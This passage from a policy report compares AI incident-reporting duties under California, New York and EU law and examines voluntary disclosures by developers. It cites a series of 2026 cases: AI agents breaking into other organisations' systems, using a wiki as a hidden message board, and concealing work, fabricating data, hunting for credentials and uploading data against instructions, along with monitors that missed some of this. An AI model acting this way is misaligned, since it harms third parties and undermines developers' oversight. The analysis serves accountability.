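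The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and given the attorney general access to the unredacted results. Without such powers, the most detailed outside account of the breach depended on OpenAI's permission. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and remedied the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said this left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

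### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same compute threshold as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the Legislature would amend it the following year. CalMatters (2025) quoted a report that lawmakers would substantially rewrite the act, "largely to align with California's language".

New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises companies. In California, reports go to an emergency response agency.

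New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that takes two weeks to decide what an alarm meant could still report on time. The deadline also applies only to events that count as incidents. Insofar as New York has adopted California's definition, including its conditions about death, injury and catastrophe, the Hugging Face breach would largely fall outside it for the same reasons as in California.

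Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes it as based on the other two and the first to require third-party audits. An auditor might find an event that the developer had overlooked or decided not to report.

California's choices matter more because the three laws are similar. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A definition that excludes nearly every event of the past year does badly by that standard. Cal OES may at least be gaining expertise, as one of the report's writers has since joined the agency.

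### Proposals to strengthen the California law

The summer's incidents quickly changed the politics. In July Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but didn't regard the work as finished. By December he supported amending the law. Newsom's administration recommended on 18 November that California expand incident reporting and give itself the authority to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier, and has said the veto was right at the time.

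On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite much of SB 53. She intends it to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. It could also issue them to obtain information about one, so the state would not have to rely on a company's choice of investigators and dates.

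The bill would also change which companies and events the law covers. It would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (*RTFB*, 2026), who supports the bill but expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems. It would also define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, which would include a well-funded start-up with little revenue.

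*What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the bill would also lower the catastrophic-risk threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. This change alone would not have made the Hugging Face breach a catastrophe, because nobody was injured. But it could make the deception category much easier to satisfy, because it is far easier to show that a model's behaviour has increased the risk of one serious injury than the risk of 50.

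AB 1 may go too far in places. An engineer who has just discovered that agents are attacking a hospital should probably spend the first hour stopping them, so a one-hour notice would have to be little more than a phone call, with details to follow. Cal OES would also receive more reports because of the bill's wider coverage, and its staff would need to be able to tell serious reports from trivial ones. The Legislature can start advancing the bill in January.

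The table compares the laws and bills. It also shows when a report on OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have been due if the alert had counted as a reportable incident and the reporting period had started that day. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| | Usual deadline | Recipient | Status | Report on the June alert due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 72 hours | Attorney general | Vetoed in 2024 | 30 June |
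| SB 53 | 15 days | Cal OES | In force since January 2026 | 12 July |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect in January 2027 | 30 June |
| AB 1 | 24 hours | State government | Introduced in December 2026 | 28 June |

### OpenAI's support for stronger rules

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the breach the company asked California to toughen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover a narrowly defined set of incidents: conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

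In a related proposal on 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that developers should have to give an organisation prompt written notice when their models, during development or evaluation, get past its security controls without authorisation (Lehane, 2026). The duty would apply if the models "materially access, alter, or destroy" protected systems or confidential information. Lehane also backed federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones.

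This duty would have been an improvement for Hugging Face, which has no right under SB 53 to hear from OpenAI. It covers testing, during which the summer's incidents happened, and applies even if nobody was injured. OpenAI has shown that it could meet the duty, since it did what the duty would require once it had traced the breach to its own agents.

The proposal fits OpenAI's other case much less well. Anyone could edit the German wiki that its agents filled with messages, so posting there bypassed no security controls, and the pages were not confidential. OpenAI would not have had to write to the person who ran the site unless the agents' disputed attempts to tamper with it counted. The proposal also would not cover failed attacks, such as the attempt to plant malicious code during AISI's test. A law could fix both gaps by requiring notice to anyone whose property or work a model has interfered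 with, although legislators would need to exclude trivial cases.

### The federal level

Congress has not passed a general law requiring AI developers to report incidents. The closest law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which covers cyberattacks. It requires companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only once CISA has issued a final rule. The agency published a draft in April 2024 and later postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

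CIRCIA would help little in a case like this one because it requires the company that suffers an incident to report it. If the rule covered Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have to report the intrusion. OpenAI might have to report what its agents did to OpenAI's own network, but not that they had attacked another company.

CAISI cannot require incident reports, and the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. The White House task force told developers to disclose incidents before it had a process for receiving the disclosures.

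The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include a procedure for telling the government about incidents, and it would be strange if they left one out after the events of the summer. But having a safety team or an auditor does not by itself give any agency a right to be told about incidents, and a company that broke a voluntary commitment would not face a penalty like California's.

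Congress may instead restrict state AI laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Whether it would override SB 53's reporting duty depends on its final wording, since a duty to report incidents is not quite the same as a rule about developing models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government had already opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

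SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would then comply with California's law too, even if it reported only to the federal government, but would break state law if it failed to meet that standard. This would spare companies from filing the same report twice. A voluntary federal document could also become binding on any developer that opted into it, although the federal government would first have to write one strict enough to qualify.

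## Reporting duties in the European Union

California decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI did report it to the EU AI Office. The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident". Article 55(1)(c) has applied since August 2025 to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73, which the EU has postponed, covers companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

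### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), from 2 December 2027 some organisations must assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights before they use it. Article 73 depends on the same classification of systems, so it should begin to matter at about the same time.

In September 2025, well before Article 73 of the AI Act was due to apply, the European Commission published draft guidance on it and asked for comments in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Under Article 73, a provider reports serious incidents to the national authority that polices product safety in the country where the incident happened. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and must also tell the Commission. An organisation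 that uses the system must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets as within 24 hours. The provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A provider that overwrote the system's logs after a fatal error, before telling the authorities, would break this rule even if it then reported on time.

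Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk once a company has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

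### The four kinds of serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, that directly or indirectly causes any of four results. The draft guidance explains how the Commission would interpret each result for high-risk systems.

- **Death, or serious harm to a person's health.** This includes an injury that puts somebody in hospital, a temporary loss of a bodily function, and a psychological illness that interferes with daily life.
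- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include patient records that nobody can reconstruct and a power substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that ended the next morning would probably not qualify, however many homes it affected.
- **Infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights.** The Act does not require this infringement to be serious. The Commission would nevertheless limit it to significant interference with people's rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity.
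- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** Property has suffered serious harm if its owner can no longer use it as intended. The loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

An AI system causes harm indirectly if a person acts on its mistake. For instance, a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on that reading and the patient gets the wrong treatment. The Commission's test is whether the harm would have happened without the system's error. The Commission would exclude harm that results from users' unexpected mistakes.

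These four results closely follow the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, and they cover security breaches just as poorly. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the owner with a working model, so under the draft guidance the theft would not be serious harm to property. A theft of personal data might infringe fundamental rights, since data protection is one of them, but a theft of source code would not.

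The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Organisations in important sectors must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Like CIRCIA in the United States, NIS2 places this duty on the organisation that suffers the incident, not on a developer whose agent caused it.

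The draft guidance is meant to keep companies from having to report the same event twice. If a provider of a listed high-risk system already has an equivalent duty under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only incidents involving fundamental rights. This applies to sectors such as water and electricity supply. The guidance leaves some overlaps to be addressed later, including the overlap with the duty to report personal data breaches.

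### How the Commission added security breaches

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the reporting duty for these models as extending to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Such breaches include cyberattacks and the copying of a model's parameters to somewhere outside the provider's control, even when the model itself does the copying. The Commission reasons that these breaches may affect two other duties in Article 55, to reduce systemic risks and to protect the model.

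The phrase "related to the model" fits an attack on a model better than an attack by one. The Code of Practice, which describes how providers can meet their duties, has nearly the opposite emphasis, because it refers to a breach that the involvement of the provider's model "led to". That wording fits the Hugging Face breach well, but it is an odd way to describe a human thief copying weights from a server, since the model did nothing. Together, the two documents probably cover AI security incidents in both the narrow and the wide sense.

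The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A developer fined for not reporting a harmless breach could argue that the Commission had added a fifth result to the Act's list of four. The Commission could reply that Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, so the term still has to be interpreted for models. That reply seems fair, and a reporting duty that did not cover the theft of a frontier model would be of little use. But the Commission's interpretation is a weaker basis for a fine than explicit wording in the Act would be.

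### What the Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025, and *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces its text. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying, and the Commission says it may face more requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

Signatories' commitment on serious incidents starts with finding them. They must monitor their own models and review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easy for users, companies that build on the model and other third parties to report incidents to the signatory or to the authorities.

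An initial report contains seven items, to the best of the company's knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what evidence exists of the model's involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The company can submit two further items later. One is a root cause analysis, including the inputs to the model, the outputs that led to the incident and any safeguard that failed. The other is any related pattern from the company's monitoring, which can include data on near misses. The EU asks for far more than the "short and plain statement" that California asks for.

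The deadline for the initial report depends on what happened. Most of the Code's deadlines match those in Article 73, but the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no equivalent there.

| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", such as a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
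| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be after it learns of the incident. OpenAI, for example, knew of the Hugging Face breach by 17 July but did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Before reporting, a company needs only a reasonably likely suspicion that its model caused the event, not proof.

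While an incident remains unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The company must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. After a serious incident or a near miss, the company may also have to revise the safety report it gave the AI Office when it released the model.

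This schedule works quite well even though engineers may not know the cause of an incident for weeks. The AI Office learns of the incident early, and the company can leave gaps in its first report as long as it says what is missing. The Code allows companies to report later in "exceptional circumstances", and a company in the middle of a crisis might be tempted to claim this exception.

### The Commission's reporting template

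The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the Code's list. Providers must submit reports through EU SEND, the Commission's secure document exchange system, as the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain.

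act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, draws attention to the Commission's statement that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm compares this to EU data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but it doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. It has reason to. The statement protects a company from the inference that it must have done something wrong because it filed a report. It is not a safe harbour, since it does not promise that the AI Office will disregard what the report contains. A root cause analysis that describes ignored alarms could be quite good evidence that a company had failed to manage its risks.

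The firm also noticed that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three types. This small defect could cause confusion when several incidents are open at once.

### The notification about Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach is the easier of OpenAI's two cases to classify. OpenAI's models were involved in a cyberattack on another company, so the five-day deadline applied. If the period began on 20 July, the initial report was due by 25 July. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI notified the AI Office but does not give the date.

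OpenAI might have had to file an earlier report. On 5 July, its staff found that agents had taken control of one of the company's internal servers. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model or its infrastructure, OpenAI had to report it by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could argue that the damage had so far stayed inside the company and was not serious. Even a prompt report would probably not have prevented the attack, because the AI Office would have had only a day to react and did not yet have the power to issue orders. But the report would have required someone at OpenAI to write down the chain of events, which might have shown the company's leaders how the agents were communicating.

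### The filing on the German wiki

OpenAI's report on DseWiki, the German site that its agents used as a message board, is much harder to classify, and it is not entirely certain that OpenAI filed one. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters, says the report was about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Regnier was answering questions about the wiki, so OpenAI more likely did report it, though he could conceivably have meant the report on Hugging Face.

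If a report exists, the Commission has not explained which reporting duty it fulfils. None of the four results in Article 3(49) fits well. Nobody was hurt, a hobby site for programmers is not critical infrastructure, and the agents' posts did not obviously infringe anyone's fundamental rights. Harm to property comes closest, since the site can hardly have served its purpose while the agents were flooding it. But a volunteer could delete the pages, and the draft guidance treats the ability to restore property as a reason to consider the harm less serious. If the harm was serious enough, OpenAI had 15 days to report it.

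The five-day deadline would apply if the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach. The agents' disputed attempts to tamper with the site would be a weak basis for calling it one, since they apparently achieved nothing. One could also argue that the breach was on OpenAI's side, because agents that should only have been able to read the web had found a way to write to it. The Commission's guidelines might cover that as a breach related to the model, but the Commission probably wrote them to address theft and sabotage.

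The Next Web had argued on 5 September that the Code sets no deadline for this kind of event, in which a model behaves in an unintended way but does no demonstrable harm. That seems the most natural reading. OpenAI may therefore have filed the report voluntarily. The Commission's guidelines encourage "proactive reporting" by providers of these models, separately from the duty to report serious incidents.

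If a deadline did apply, whether OpenAI met it would depend on when the company became aware that its agents were involved. The table shows the earliest and latest plausible dates for that.

| OpenAI became aware on | Five-day deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June, when visitors from its network began browsing the wiki | 26 June | 6 July |
| 4 September, when Reuters published the story | 9 September | 19 September |

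If OpenAI became aware of the incident on 4 September, a report that reached the Commission by 7 September would have met either deadline. If it became aware in June, a report filed in September would have been about two months late or more. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, which makes the September date hard to defend. OpenAI might argue that the company did not become aware of an incident just because a few employees looked at a website in June. The Code refers only to when "Signatories become aware", so a company whose staff are slow to pass on bad news internally could benefit from the delay.

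Regnier would not say when the Commission received the report. He told journalists that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take, and added that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI. These remarks do not show whether the Commission considers the wiki case a serious incident. They therefore leave unclear whether another developer that finds its own agents posting on an obscure website would have five days to report it, 15 days or no duty to report it at all.

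### Models that a company never releases

According to The Next Web, OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. This matters because the AI Act mainly regulates products. It defines a provider as anyone who places a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, a model that is never released is not a general-purpose model under the Act, even if it breaches another organisation's servers.

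The Commission disagrees. It told Tech Policy Press that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Its guidelines cite passages in the Act's preamble about a model's "entire lifecycle" in support. The guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, before and after release.

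Under that definition, a commercial model tested with its filters switched off is still the model on the market. The same is true of an unreleased version built on the pre-training run of a released one. The definition is harder to apply to a model that has its own pre-training run and is retired without ever being sold.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the unreleased model and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol both drove the agents in the Hugging Face breach. The Code's only test is whether the involvement of a company's model led to the breach, directly or indirectly, so GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement was probably enough to make it reportable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* likewise argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The next breach could easily involve only an unreleased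 model, since companies tend to use their newest models internally first.

Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that experts have not agreed how the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. But lawyers who spoke to Euronews said that the research exemption puts testing outside the Office's reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

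The Commission's reading is more practical. Suppose an agent running on an unreleased model breaks into a hospital's network in March, and the developer decides in June whether to sell the model. If the duty depended on release, nobody would know in March whether the five-day deadline had started. The Act also requires companies to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before training is complete if they can foresee that it will pass the compute threshold, which would be strange if the law did not cover models before their release. However, the research exemption is in the text of the Act, while the preamble only helps to interpret that text. The Court of Justice could reasonably decide either way.

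A broad definition of a model can also help developers. Under the guidelines, developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, and this applies to a model's "entire lifecycle". A new version developed from an old pre-training run therefore seems to get the extra time too, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting might be able to do so for another eight months.

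### Incidents that the provider does not notice

The Code's reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, not when it should have become aware, so they give no protection if the company does not notice the incident. Taken alone, this rule would reward developers for poor monitoring.

Article 55 partly corrects the problem by requiring providers to track serious incidents as well as report them. A company that never looked for incidents could breach the tracking duty even if no reporting deadline had started. act legal describes the Commission's reasoning as practical, since the information that reveals an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten before anyone looks for it. However, the AI Office would normally learn of poor tracking only when somebody else discovered the incident.

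In September 2026, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

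Soares describes that as failing to submit a report the Act required. Euractiv more cautiously notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. There was nothing to report if the agents only fetched public files, and at most a near miss if they tried to exploit a flaw and failed. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument for not filing a report. But that argument relies on OpenAI's own account of logs the public cannot see, and outsiders had to bring the event to light.

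The wiki case is a less clear example. The Next Web says that no monitoring caught it, but the visits from OpenAI's network in June suggest that some employees had seen the messages. Those employees may not have recognised the messages as something a regulator would want to know about. Better monitoring would not fix that, but a clear definition might.

The Code's requirement to accept reports from third parties could help if people knew where to send them. DseWiki's moderator could not have reported the messages to OpenAI without knowing whose agents had written them, and a volunteer running a small website is unlikely to have heard of the AI Office. The Act lets companies that build products on a model lodge a formal complaint against its provider, but it does not give that right to an outsider whose website the model has filled with messages.

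Several proposals would make the AI Office less dependent on what developers notice. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Martino Lena considers access necessary but not sufficient, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. In November, civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission's general position is that it already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

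### Enforcement since August 2026

The reporting duty applied for a year before the Commission could penalise anyone for ignoring it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can also be fined for supplying incomplete information, according to The Next Web. Following the Code may reduce a company's fine. The maximum fine for failing to report is the same under the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

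Some of these powers are poorly suited to the events of 2026. An order to withdraw a model from the market has no effect if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify what they could require instead, such as restrictions on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

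The Commission began by requesting information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which suggests that it considers testing to be within its powers. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the AI Office had found the documents they had already volunteered insufficient.

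By late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions. Citing the news outlet Rapporteur, Uuk writes that the Commission asked how their risk assessments and safety practices had changed, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Complete incident reports would already have included this information. The November letter to EU leaders urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, so it had evidently not yet taken those steps.

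## What developers disclose voluntarily

Although no law clearly required it, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their models' misbehaviour. California's reporting duty mostly applies once somebody has been hurt, and reports under the EU's AI Act go to a regulator, not to the public. Voluntary disclosure can cover events these laws miss, but the company usually decides what to disclose, when to disclose it and what to call it.

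### OpenAI's misalignment framework

OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September 2026, eleven days after it confirmed that its agents had taken over the German wiki. The framework covers cases that OpenAI chooses to make public. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, including on incident response.

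Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure:

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case.
2. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it.
3. OpenAI puts the case on one of three tracks: "ready for disclosure", "minor investigation" or "larger investigation".
4. It aims to publish a report within six business days on the first track and 12 on the second. The third track takes longer and is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.
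5. It may publish an initial notice before an investigation is complete. It may also delay the details because of security, legal obligations or responsible disclosure, the custom of giving an organisation time to fix a flaw before announcing it.
6. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident, but whom the reviewers overrule, can take the matter to senior leadership.

The first six reports came out alongside the framework. According to Fried and Sabin, they describe what the models did and what the models were trying to achieve. In some cases, they also include when the behaviour happened, how often it happened and which model was involved.

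The tracks are awkward for outsiders because a case that affects nobody outside OpenAI could be public in just over a week, while one that affects another organisation will probably go on the slowest track, for which Fried and Sabin report no target. OpenAI has a reason for this, since it may need to agree the details with the other organisation. On the 12-day track, a report on the wiki case would have been due around 8 July, three days before agents attacked Hugging Face, counting from 21 June, when visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the wiki. But the case involved somebody else's website, so it might well have gone on the slowest track.

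### The first six reports

Four kinds of behaviour account for all six cases.

| Type | What happened |
|---|---|
| Concealment | An unreleased model wrote directions to ignore its developer into summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. |
| Concealment | During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data. |
| Seeking credentials without permission | A model looked for access keys that other people had exposed by accident. When it could not get the information it needed, it fabricated earnings data. |
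| Putting data on the public internet | Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services on two occasions, without asking the user. |
| Putting data on the public internet | A group of agents uploaded a workbook so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files. |
| Communicating across separate tasks | Models used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers between training samples that should have been separate. |

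Few of these cases would concern a regulator whose law covers deaths and injuries. The concealment cases come closest, because California's definition includes deception of the developer, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The reports are more useful to other developers. A company that trains its own agents can check its logs for the same behaviour, and the last case resembles the way OpenAI's agents communicated before they attacked Hugging Face.

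OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour it observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before the reports came out. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI discovered the October incident several months late. A target of six business days would not shorten that kind of delay, because no one can flag an incident before noticing it.

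### OpenAI as the only judge

OpenAI wrote the criteria, and its staff review the cases and choose the track. An employee who disagrees can appeal only to the company's leaders, who probably have the most to lose from an embarrassing report. No outsider takes part, and OpenAI faces no penalty if it misses a target.

None of the six reports in the first batch concerns the Australian health portal that an OpenAI agent broke into in June. OpenAI may have been handling that case as a security incident, or may still have been investigating it. Either way, the six reports were not a complete account of the year's serious misalignment.

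OpenAI's approach has some reasonable points in its favour. Its staff have the logs, so they would have to do most of the reviewing even if a regulator made the final decision. Because any employee can flag a case, more people are likely to know about it, which makes it harder to hide. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI says it leans towards transparency when it is unsure how significant an incident is, and it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. The first reports were also unflattering to the company.

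These points support having the framework, but they do not answer the objection. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that decisions about how AI advances must rest on evidence that people outside the leading developers can examine. Outsiders can read the six reports, but they cannot see which cases, or how many, the reviewers rejected. OpenAI could fix part of this with little effort by publishing how many cases its employees flag, how many go on each track and how many it decides not to disclose. AISI did something similar when it reported 122 runs along with the 10 that had gone wrong.

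### Anthropic's four intrusions

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It started with 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days before it told the public. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

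Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In all four, Anthropic told the model in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave the model access.

- Early 2026: in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
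- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available to the public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

What a developer can disclose voluntarily depends on how well it searches for incidents. Anthropic's July search missed the January break-in. Staff found the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, the nonprofit that was going to review the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used automated tools to examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe. It also tested its monitoring tools on the incidents and found that one group of newer monitors would have missed what Mythos 5 did.

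Meta and Google have since confirmed similar events. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### How Anthropic's labels changed

Anthropic described the July intrusions in three different ways within six weeks. It has used other terms for later events.

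| Date | Events | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | The first three intrusions | "Closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure |
| 31 August | The same three | A failure of operational security, with two alignment issues |
| 9 September | All four intrusions | Misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness |
| 9 October | Actions on real websites | "Unintended model actions" |
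| 23 October | Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test | "Unsanctioned actions" |

A "harness" is the software that runs a model during a test, so under the first label most of the blame fell on the set-up. Anthropic reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. Its main evidence was statements to that effect in the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) took a middle position while the investigation continued.

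By September, Anthropic had run experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still continued in most cases and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made "such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

In July, Anthropic cited the internal research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. The September summary reports that when researchers re-ran the model, it continued the attack more often than not, and Anthropic now says the original decision may have been luck. The summary also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account does not mention.

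Anthropic was still right to publish in July. The affected organisations and other developers had the main facts within a week of the discovery, and Anthropic corrected its account itself. Only its explanation of the cause was unreliable, and that explanation was also the one that reflected best on its models. A first report is safer if it describes what happened to whom and leaves the cause open. The EU's Code of Practice lets companies submit the root cause later.

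### Claude's actions on real websites

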